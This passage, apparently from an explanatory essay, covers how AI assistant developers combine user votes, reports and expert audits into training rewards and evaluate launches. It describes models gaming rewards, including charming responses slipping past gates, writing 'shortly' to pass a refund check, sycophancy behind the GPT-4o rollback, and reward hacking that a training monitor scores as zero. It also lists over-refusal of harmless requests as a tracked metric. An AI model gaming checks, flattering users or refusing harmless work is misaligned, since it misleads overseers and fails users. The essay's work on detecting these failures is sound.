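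Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ is between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 90 thumbs-up, 50 thumbs-down and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 0.56 and 0.83. When avoiding harm matters most, they suggest a ratio below 1. These weights only balance the two labels, so the developer still has to correct for differences in propensity.

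In the researchers' tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though its training data came from splitting preference pairs into single examples. One model scored 53.5 on math problems after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. It still scored 50.0 when KTO used only one response from each pair. With another model, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to about 13 to compensate, and KTO still did better than DPO.

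None of the data came from users voting in a deployed assistant, so the tests provide little evidence about votes that users cast selectively. The results also depended on the settings. Halving $\lambda_D$ cut the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no loss is best everywhere. They recommend KTO for good-or-bad labels, especially unbalanced ones, and DPO for pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

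The same kind of loss can also use finer scores. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) converts scores for images and videos into good and bad labels, using a cutoff derived from the data, and gives less weight to scores near the cutoff. A developer could apply this method to the output of a latent variable model, so that a response with a 95% chance of being good counts for much more than one with a 55% chance.

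### One reward from several kinds of feedback

A developer who matches each signal to its own loss has to train one model on several losses. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They generated six kinds of feedback (ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description) for ten simulated control tasks, such as walking and merging into traffic, then trained a reward model on each kind.

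Comparisons, the usual choice for language models, had no special advantage. Descriptions, which scored whole groups of similar situations, generally did best and were least affected by noise, though real people would find them hard to give. A reward model's agreement with the true reward was also a poor predictor of how well it trained an agent. Agents came close to expert performance on one task with rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward, but did badly on another even though the correlation was high.

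The researchers then averaged the six reward models. On one task the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but on another it did no better than the typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Weighting each model by its confidence didn't reliably fix this. The test was also easier than using a product log would be, because all six kinds of feedback, though sometimes noisy, were derived from the same true reward, whereas the employee's thumbs-up and her report reflect different goals.

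Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) object in *MAVRL* that averaging mixes scores on different scales. They instead fit a single reward to all the feedback, with a separate formula for how each kind arises. For example, the method learns the cutoffs between star ratings, so the step from three stars to four can be larger than from one to two.

Their formula for stops would suit coding agents. The chance that a supervisor interrupts at step $\tau$ is

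$$1 - \exp\left(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t} \Delta_t\right)$$

where $\Delta_t$ is how much worse step $t$ was than the best available action, $\lambda$ is the supervisor's strictness and $\rho$ makes older mistakes fade. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.8$ and three mistakes of size 1 in a row, the chance of an interruption rises from 39% to 59% to 70%. The blame for a stop at the third step therefore falls on all three, and not just on the command that was on the screen.

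On control tasks, the joint method beat training on any single kind of feedback, and it needed no hand-set weights between the losses. But it doesn't settle which kind of feedback should have authority over the others. It treats each kind as independent evidence about the same reward, so a million votes will outweigh a hundred upheld reports unless the formula for votes accounts for what voters can't see.

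Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, put ratings and comparisons on one scale by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. On synthetic data with a fixed budget, combining them worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the method could choose which items to compare. The method used ratings, which took less of the budget, to find promising candidates, and then used comparisons to rank them. An assistant's developer could likewise use votes to shortlist responses and pay annotators to compare only those.

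Developers usually run imitation training and preference training in sequence. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) combines them by fitting one reward and one model to both kinds of data at once.

### Weights, constraints, gates and separate models

Suppose reward models have scored two responses as follows. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval |
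|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Response B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A is more helpful and safer, but users like B much more. The simplest way to combine the scores is a *weighted sum*. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and $w$ on approval, A scores $0.83 + 0.2w$ and B scores $0.73 + 0.9w$. B overtakes A when $0.7w > 0.1$, or when $w$ is above about 0.14. Meta tried approval weights of 0.1, which would favor A here, and 0.3, which would favor B.

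A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between approval and helpfulness. At $w = 0.3$, an extra 0.1 of approval makes up for a loss of about 0.04 in helpfulness, however unhelpful the response already is. The rate also depends on the units. If the developer retrains the approval model and its scores come out twice as spread out, B overtakes A at $w = 0.07$ instead of 0.14, so the same $w$ now gives approval more influence. Developers should therefore put the scores on a common scale before setting weights, and recheck the scale after every retraining.

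A *constraint* sets a minimum score for one quality, and high scores on other qualities can't make up for missing it. If every response must score at least 0.85 on safety, B is ruled out regardless of its approval score. If the minimum is 0.75, both responses pass and the constraint has no effect. In practice, training often enforces a constraint only on average, by raising the weight on safety until the average passes. This is much weaker, because a model that gives A half the time and B half the time has an average safety of exactly 0.85. It would satisfy the constraint while still giving the response that the developer meant to forbid.

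A *gate* counts approval only if a response passes a quality bar. If the bar is 0.75 on helpfulness, B fails it and loses its approval bonus, so B scores 0.73 and A wins at any approval weight. Unlike a constraint, the gate doesn't rule out B, which would still outscore a response that was worse on both helpfulness and safety.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, approval weight 0.1 | A wins, 0.85 to 0.82 |
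| Weighted sum, approval weight 0.3 | B wins, 1.00 to 0.89 |
| Safety at least 0.85 for every response, approval weight 0.3 | A wins, B is excluded |
| Approval counts only if helpfulness is at least 0.75, approval weight 0.3 | A wins, 0.89 to 0.73 |

The gate's weakness is its abrupt threshold. At an approval weight of 0.3, a charming response that moves from 0.74 to 0.76 on helpfulness gains 0.014 for being more helpful and 0.27 for crossing the threshold. Training will strongly reinforce anything that lifts the helpfulness score past that point, including the helpfulness model's mistakes. A gradual gate weakens this incentive. If approval counts by a factor of $\sigma((h - 0.75)/0.05)$, where $h$ is helpfulness, A keeps 73% of its approval and B keeps 27%, and B overtakes A only when the approval weight exceeds about 1.04.

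The developer can also train *separate models for separate contexts*, or keep one model and switch between reward functions. Approval could have a large weight for birthday messages and none for emails about refunds. Han and colleagues at Meta did part of this by giving each reward model its own set of prompts, such as adversarial prompts for safety, and found that matching the prompts to the reward model was important. Splitting the data this way leaves less for each context, and some prompts will be assigned to the wrong one. The developer should assign the context from the prompt alone, because if the response counts too, the model can learn to make a refund email look like friendly chat.

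For the shop, these methods work best together. The refund-period check can be a constraint on every email. Approval can then have a small weight in choosing among the emails that pass, but only for those that also pass the helpfulness gate.

### When users want different things

Separate reward functions help only if the developer knows which context applies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the user's income, mood or idea of a good answer. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

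Suppose the assistant can write an email that is brief, detailed or rambling. Sixty percent of users rank these, from best to worst, as brief, detailed, rambling. The other 40% rank them as detailed, rambling, brief.

| Email | Beats brief | Beats detailed | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

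The reward model ranks the detailed email first, although 60% of users prefer the brief one. The detailed email ranks first because it beats the rambling one in every comparison. Without the rambling email, the brief one would rank first, so the developer influences the result just by choosing which drafts to compare.

Users can also influence it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the rambling email better than the detailed one, the detailed email's average would fall to 40% and the brief one would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training gives people this incentive.

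Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from the paper, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users are poor and each gains 10 units of benefit from the information, while every other user loses 1 unit in wasted time. Mentioning the grant produces an average benefit of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Average benefit isn't always the right goal, though, since maximizing it can let the people with the most extreme preferences determine the outcome.

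Changing the loss doesn't settle which feedback to treat as ground truth. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that KTO, with equal weights, moves the model toward what the majority prefers. DPO can end up favoring the minority's choice if the original model strongly favored it. With a 60–40 split in preferences and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when the original model was more than 58 times as likely to write the minority's choice as the majority's.

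Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread warns that people disagree about a response for reasons the reward model can't see.

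They tested this on a public data set that mixes comparisons labelled for helpfulness with comparisons labelled for harmlessness. The responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in the estimated scores for each half alone, but only 53% for the mixture, so the method had detected the missing context. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower.

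This caution counts against anything people disagree about, so it could suppress the Pell Grant information even further. It is also a second-best solution when the developer knows which label is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that separate models would be ideal in that case. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer just 3.7% of the time, though it was useless for judging helpfulness. A feedback log shows whether a label came from a vote or a report, so the developer has no reason to pool the two. The chatbot could also ask students whether they need financial aid.

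### How far to push an imperfect reward

Even a carefully combined reward is a proxy for the real aim, and the harder training optimizes it, the less reliably its score measures that aim. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimized against them. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

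When the model wrote $n$ responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(a - bd), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the drift from the original model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at $d = a/b$. Since drift is the square of $d$, four times the best amount of drift wipes out the whole gain. Reinforcement learning produced a different curve that also rose and fell.

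Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Like stopping training early, the drift penalty limited how far the model moved but did not improve the result for a given amount of movement. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for methods like DPO, so training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

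The 2022 study didn't establish how much drift a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score.

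More data therefore helps slowly. In the simplest form of the rule, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by about 40%. Ten times as many justify at most 2.3 more units of drift, because $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons and then removes the drift penalty allows far more drift than the data can support.

These experiments make human feedback look more reliable than it is, though. The gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the only errors were random noise and the proxy's failure to match the gold model. Real votes also contain systematic bias, which more data doesn't remove. If the gold model represented employees who like the three-day refund promise, its score would rise as the emails got worse.

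*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the harm from an imperfect proxy reward grows exponentially as the developer weakens the drift penalty, and explains why combining several reward models helps. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of plausible rewards, all correlated with the true one. Neither defense helps if all the rewards share a bias, as reward models trained on the same votes would.

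Constraints and gates also become less reliable under optimization if a learned model does the scoring. Among thousands of candidate emails, some will pass a safety threshold of 0.85 only because the safety model overrated them, and if those emails are also the most charming, training will favor them. A program that compares the refund period in an email with the policy doesn't have this problem. For qualities that no program can check, the developer has to limit the model's drift and stop training when a measure outside the reward stops improving.

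## Testing the choice before and after training

The best measure outside the reward is an audit set, a random sample of cases that experts judge or the developer checks against real outcomes. The developer should draw this set before training anything, to find out how often each candidate signal is wrong while the target is still easy to change.

### Drawing the audit set

The sample must include responses that received no feedback, since they are most of what users see. But a simple random sample contains few votes. If 1.5% of responses get a thumbs-up, a sample of 1,000 will include about 15 of them. The developer can instead sample at random within each feedback group, as in this illustrative audit.

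| Group | Share of all responses | Audited | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 1.5% | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.5% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| No vote | 98% | 400 | 84 | 21% |

About 15% of the responses that users marked as good are wrong. The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points either way. A thumbs-up does carry some information, since responses without a vote fail 21% of the time, but it is far from a guarantee.

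The developer estimates the failure rate for the whole product by weighting each group by its share of traffic, which gives 21%. The unweighted rate is higher, at 25%, because thumbs-down responses make up a much larger share of the audit than of ordinary traffic.

The judges need the facts that users lacked, such as the refund policy, and they shouldn't know how the user voted. They have to judge every response in the sample. If they skip the long, difficult ones, and those fail more often, the audit results will look too good. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when labels are missing for reasons connected to the outcome, even a careful statistical correction gives biased estimates.

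### Reading the disagreements

An error rate measures only how often a signal is wrong. To find out why, the developer can split the 400 thumbs-up responses by what else happened to them.

| What else happened | Responses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sent the draft unchanged | 240 | 24 | 10% |
| User edited it, then sent it | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| User regenerated it, then came back to it | 40 | 8 | 20% |
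| User later reported it | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The reported drafts have by far the highest failure rate, and someone should read all 20 of them. But the largest number of failures, 24, is among drafts that users liked and sent unchanged. A developer who read only the cases where signals conflict would miss these failures.

Suppose the shop reads all 60 failures and finds a wrong refund period in 40, an unclear or rude passage in 12, and a mistake by an expert in the other 8. The main remedy is then a policy check, and a different user signal might not help. Correcting the 8 mistakes would also lower the failure rate to 13%. But the shop should recheck some responses that passed too, because correcting the experts only when they were too harsh would bias the audit.

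### Five kinds of evidence about a signal

An audit compares a signal with the experts' verdicts, but a developer also needs to know what the signal measures. Milli and colleagues take five kinds of validity evidence from the 2014 handbook *Standards for educational and psychological testing* and apply them to recommender systems. Each kind of evidence suggests a test for an assistant.

1. *Content.* The signals have to cover the whole of the intended quality. A measure of socio-economic status that includes income but not wealth leaves out part of the concept. The shop can list what makes a refund email good and write next to each item which signal would reveal a failure. If only a rare report would reveal a wrong refund period, reweighting votes and edits can't fill the gap.
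2. *Cognitive processes.* People have to give the signal for the reason the developer assumes. Students might pass a reading test by picking the longest answers, so researchers can ask them to think aloud. The shop can ask a dozen employees to talk through their clicks.
3. *Internal structure.* The signals should relate to one another as theory predicts. On a test with increasingly difficult questions, students should do worse toward the end. Drafts that employees send unchanged should likewise pass the audit more often than drafts they rewrite heavily.
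4. *Relations with other variables.* A new measure of depression should correlate with existing measures of depression more than with measures of other disorders. The shop can ask employees a week later whether they still stand behind an email, and check that the signal predicts their answers better than it predicts the email's length. It can also change the customer's name and see whether the score changes.
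5. *Consequences.* If a math test sorts students into classes and they learn no more than before, the test may be at fault. For the shop, complaints about refunds should fall once it has trained on the signal.

Only the last test has to wait until after training. A good result on one test doesn't make up for a bad result on another. Votes might predict employees' later opinions very well and still be useless for refund periods.

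### Correcting a cheap measure

Experts can judge a few hundred responses, while a proxy such as an AI judge can score all of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses the experts' verdicts to correct the proxy's average.

Suppose an AI judge passes 88% of 100,000 responses. In a random audit set of 400, it passes 86% and the experts pass 79%, so it is too generous by 7 points. The corrected estimate is

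$$\underbrace{88\%}_{\text{proxy, all responses}} - \underbrace{(86\% - 79\%)}_{\text{proxy's average error}} = 81\%$$

This is higher than the experts' 79% because the AI judge passed fewer responses in the audit set than overall, which suggests the sample was slightly worse than ordinary traffic.

The approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

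where $n$ is the number of audited responses and $N$ the number the proxy scored. The first variance, $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$, measures how much the proxy's error varies from one response to the next, and $\sigma^2_f$ measures how much its scores vary. If the AI judge wrongly passes 10% of the audited responses and wrongly fails 3%, the margin is 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the experts alone. To reach 3.5 without the AI judge, the experts would have to judge about 530 responses.

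A worse proxy can widen the margin. One that wrongly passes 17% and wrongly fails 10% has the same average error of 7 points, but its margin is 5.0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the proxy's scores by an adjustable weight. With a suitable weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the experts' verdicts alone.

Without correction, the AI judge's 88% would be wrong but look very precise, with a margin of only 0.2 points. In experiments reported in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

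The correction requires a random sample of the same traffic and a proxy that wasn't trained on the audit labels. Song and colleagues found that using the same data for training and correction makes the intervals too narrow. The open-source tool in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) draws the sample, checks whether it looks representative and applies the correction.

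Each new model also needs its own audit. Suppose the AI judge passes 95% of good responses from both the old and the new model, but passes 50% of the old model's bad responses and 80% of the new model's, because the new model's are more charming. If 80% of the old model's responses are good, the judge passes 86% of them, so the correction is to subtract 6 points. If only 75% of the new model's responses are good, the judge passes 91%. Applying the old correction gives 85%, so the new model appears 5 points better than the old one when it is 5 points worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with real models. On a set of biology questions, using one correction for two models gave a confident result in favor of the less accurate one.

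### Keeping one signal out of training

A signal is no longer an independent test once a developer trains on it. Before training, votes correlate with quality partly because users respond to quality. Training favors anything that raises the score, including errors in the score. Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Responses that score 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point better in quality. A developer who measured progress with the same score would report twice the real gain.

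*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) studies monitors that developers include in the training objective to discourage reward hacking. In one setup, runs that differed only in random seed ranged from little reward hacking to almost nothing but reward hacking. The typical monitor score was still zero at the end of every run, which made the training look completely successful.

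The developer should therefore hold back at least one signal from training. For the shop, customers' complaints would be a good choice, since they come from different people and arrive after the consequences have occurred.

Holding a signal back also means not using it to choose among versions. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions and measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The highest-scoring one will appear almost 2 points better than average by luck alone. To avoid this bias, the developer can choose a version using one sample and test it on another.

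Sometimes, though, the best signal is too useful in training to reserve for testing. The refund-period check is the obvious constraint to train with, and the shop should use it even if that means losing a clean test. But a model trained against the check may learn to pass it by writing "shortly" instead of a date, so auditors should judge whether the customer would learn the correct refund period.

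### Outcomes that arrive too late

Some effects appear months after the developer has to decide. A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement used in place of a later one, as tumor size is used in place of survival in cancer trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into a prediction of the long-term outcome.

1. Take older data that include both the early measurements and the long-term outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measurements.
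2. Randomly assign users to the old or new version and record the early measurements.
3. Predict each user's long-term outcome and compare the two groups' averages.

Suppose the shop wants customers to buy again within a year. In its older data, each extra percentage point of correct emails is associated with 0.5 points more repeat customers, and each extra point of complaints with 0.3 points fewer. If a new version raises correct emails by 4 points and complaints by 2, the predicted change in repeat customers is $0.5 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 2 = 1.4$ points.

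Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. Their estimate from employment in the first six quarters was close to the effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

Even in a randomized test, the method needs two strong assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. *Comparability* means that early results predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the new test as in the old data. Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets alone can't show whether these assumptions hold.

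Optimizing a proxy can break comparability. In one published example, people who click on informative ads often go on to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait ad earns more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) notes that comparability fails whenever the intervention changes how the early measurement relates to the outcome. Training on votes can change that relationship. A thumbs-up may predict that a customer will return while users give it for correct emails, but stop predicting this once the model has learned to get it by being charming.

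A proxy can mislead even without such gaming. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites a 2013 result by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele that a positive correlation between proxy and outcome doesn't guarantee that raising the proxy improves the outcome. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal describe how this could happen on a streaming service in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024).

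An assistant could have the same problem. Suppose half its users are enthusiasts who have 10 chats a week, and 98% of them stay for the year. The other half are occasional users who have 2 chats a week, and 60% of them stay. With a new version, the enthusiasts have 14 chats a week and just as many stay, but the occasional users drop to 1.5 chats and only 50% stay. Average use rises from 6 chats to 7.75, while the share of users who stay falls from 79% to 74%. A developer who looked at the two groups separately would see early on that the occasional users were chatting less, a warning that more of them might leave. *PROXIMA* (2026) automates the search for such groups.

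Reversals may be uncommon. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that most of the 26 experts at a workshop, drawn from online platforms and universities, didn't consider reversals a widespread problem. In 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week results led to the same launch decision as the two-month results 95% of the time.

But the experts named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Changing an assistant's target signal also changes content quality, so the 95% figure gives developers little assurance.

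Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. A developer could keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months and compare their outcomes with those of users on the new one. The developer still has to choose the right outcome to measure, since most of the platforms' evidence is about activity and retention, not benefit to users.

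### Launching, monitoring and rolling back

The developer should write down the launch rule before seeing the results, and can first try it on past launches. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) did this with 123 past tests at Netflix, estimating the gain each candidate rule would have produced. The rule also has to balance a noisy main outcome against a more sensitive proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) recommends relying more on the main outcome when the test is larger, and more on the proxy when the proxy is better.

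Live tests and expert judgment will sometimes conflict, as they did before the GPT-4o launch. A sensible rule is that a specific concern from an expert delays the launch until somebody has measured it, even if the new version gets more thumbs-up votes. If an expert thinks the new version flatters people, the developer can have both versions answer the same 200 prompts and ask judges, who don't know which is which, to pick the more flattering answer to each. If they pick the new version 120 times (60%, with a margin of error of 7 points), the concern is justified. If they pick it 104 times, any difference is probably small and the launch can go ahead.

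After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers can find problems, but they aren't typical users, so their reactions don't show how common a problem will be.

After the launch, the developer should track behavior as well as approval.

| What to track | What a shift may mean |
|---|---|
| Agreement with users who are wrong | The model has become more sycophantic |
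| Model refusals of harmless requests | The penalty for reports is too heavy |
| Share of an agent's responses that contain edits | The model is avoiding penalties, as Cursor's was when its editing rate fell |
| Length, exclamation marks and goodbyes | The model is copying features that go with votes |
| Share of responses that receive any vote | Propensity has changed, so vote totals are no longer comparable |
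| Failures among the examples used for training | The target signal is letting in bad lessons, a warning sign in Kongsilp's experiments |
| Audited failure rate, by topic and user group | Quality itself has changed |

A developer who checks 20 such measures every week, with an alarm at two standard errors, should expect about one false alarm a week. After most alarms, the developer should therefore read responses and run a fresh audit, which has to be large enough to confirm a problem. If the failure rate rises from 21% to 25%, the developer can't reliably distinguish the rise from chance by auditing 400 responses from each version, but usually can with 1,000 from each.

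The developer should roll back immediately, without waiting for statistics, if reviewers confirm that the new version does something severely harmful that the old one didn't, such as telling users to stop taking their medication. It should also roll back immediately if the audited failure rate rises by more than a limit set in advance, or if a tracked behavior changes sharply and nobody can explain why. The developer must keep the old version ready to restore, and shouldn't use feedback on the faulty version in the next round of training without reviewing it.

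A rollback restores the old model but doesn't fix the target signal. The developer can first retrain with a lower weight on the signal. If the model's score on that signal rises again while audited quality falls, the developer needs a new target. A new target may also be needed if the interface changes, for instance if "regenerate" starts to delete the old version, or if the signal gradually becomes less reliable. If the failure rate among thumbs-up responses rose from 15% to 25% over a year, the developer should stop treating votes as ground truth, even if every launch that year had gone well.
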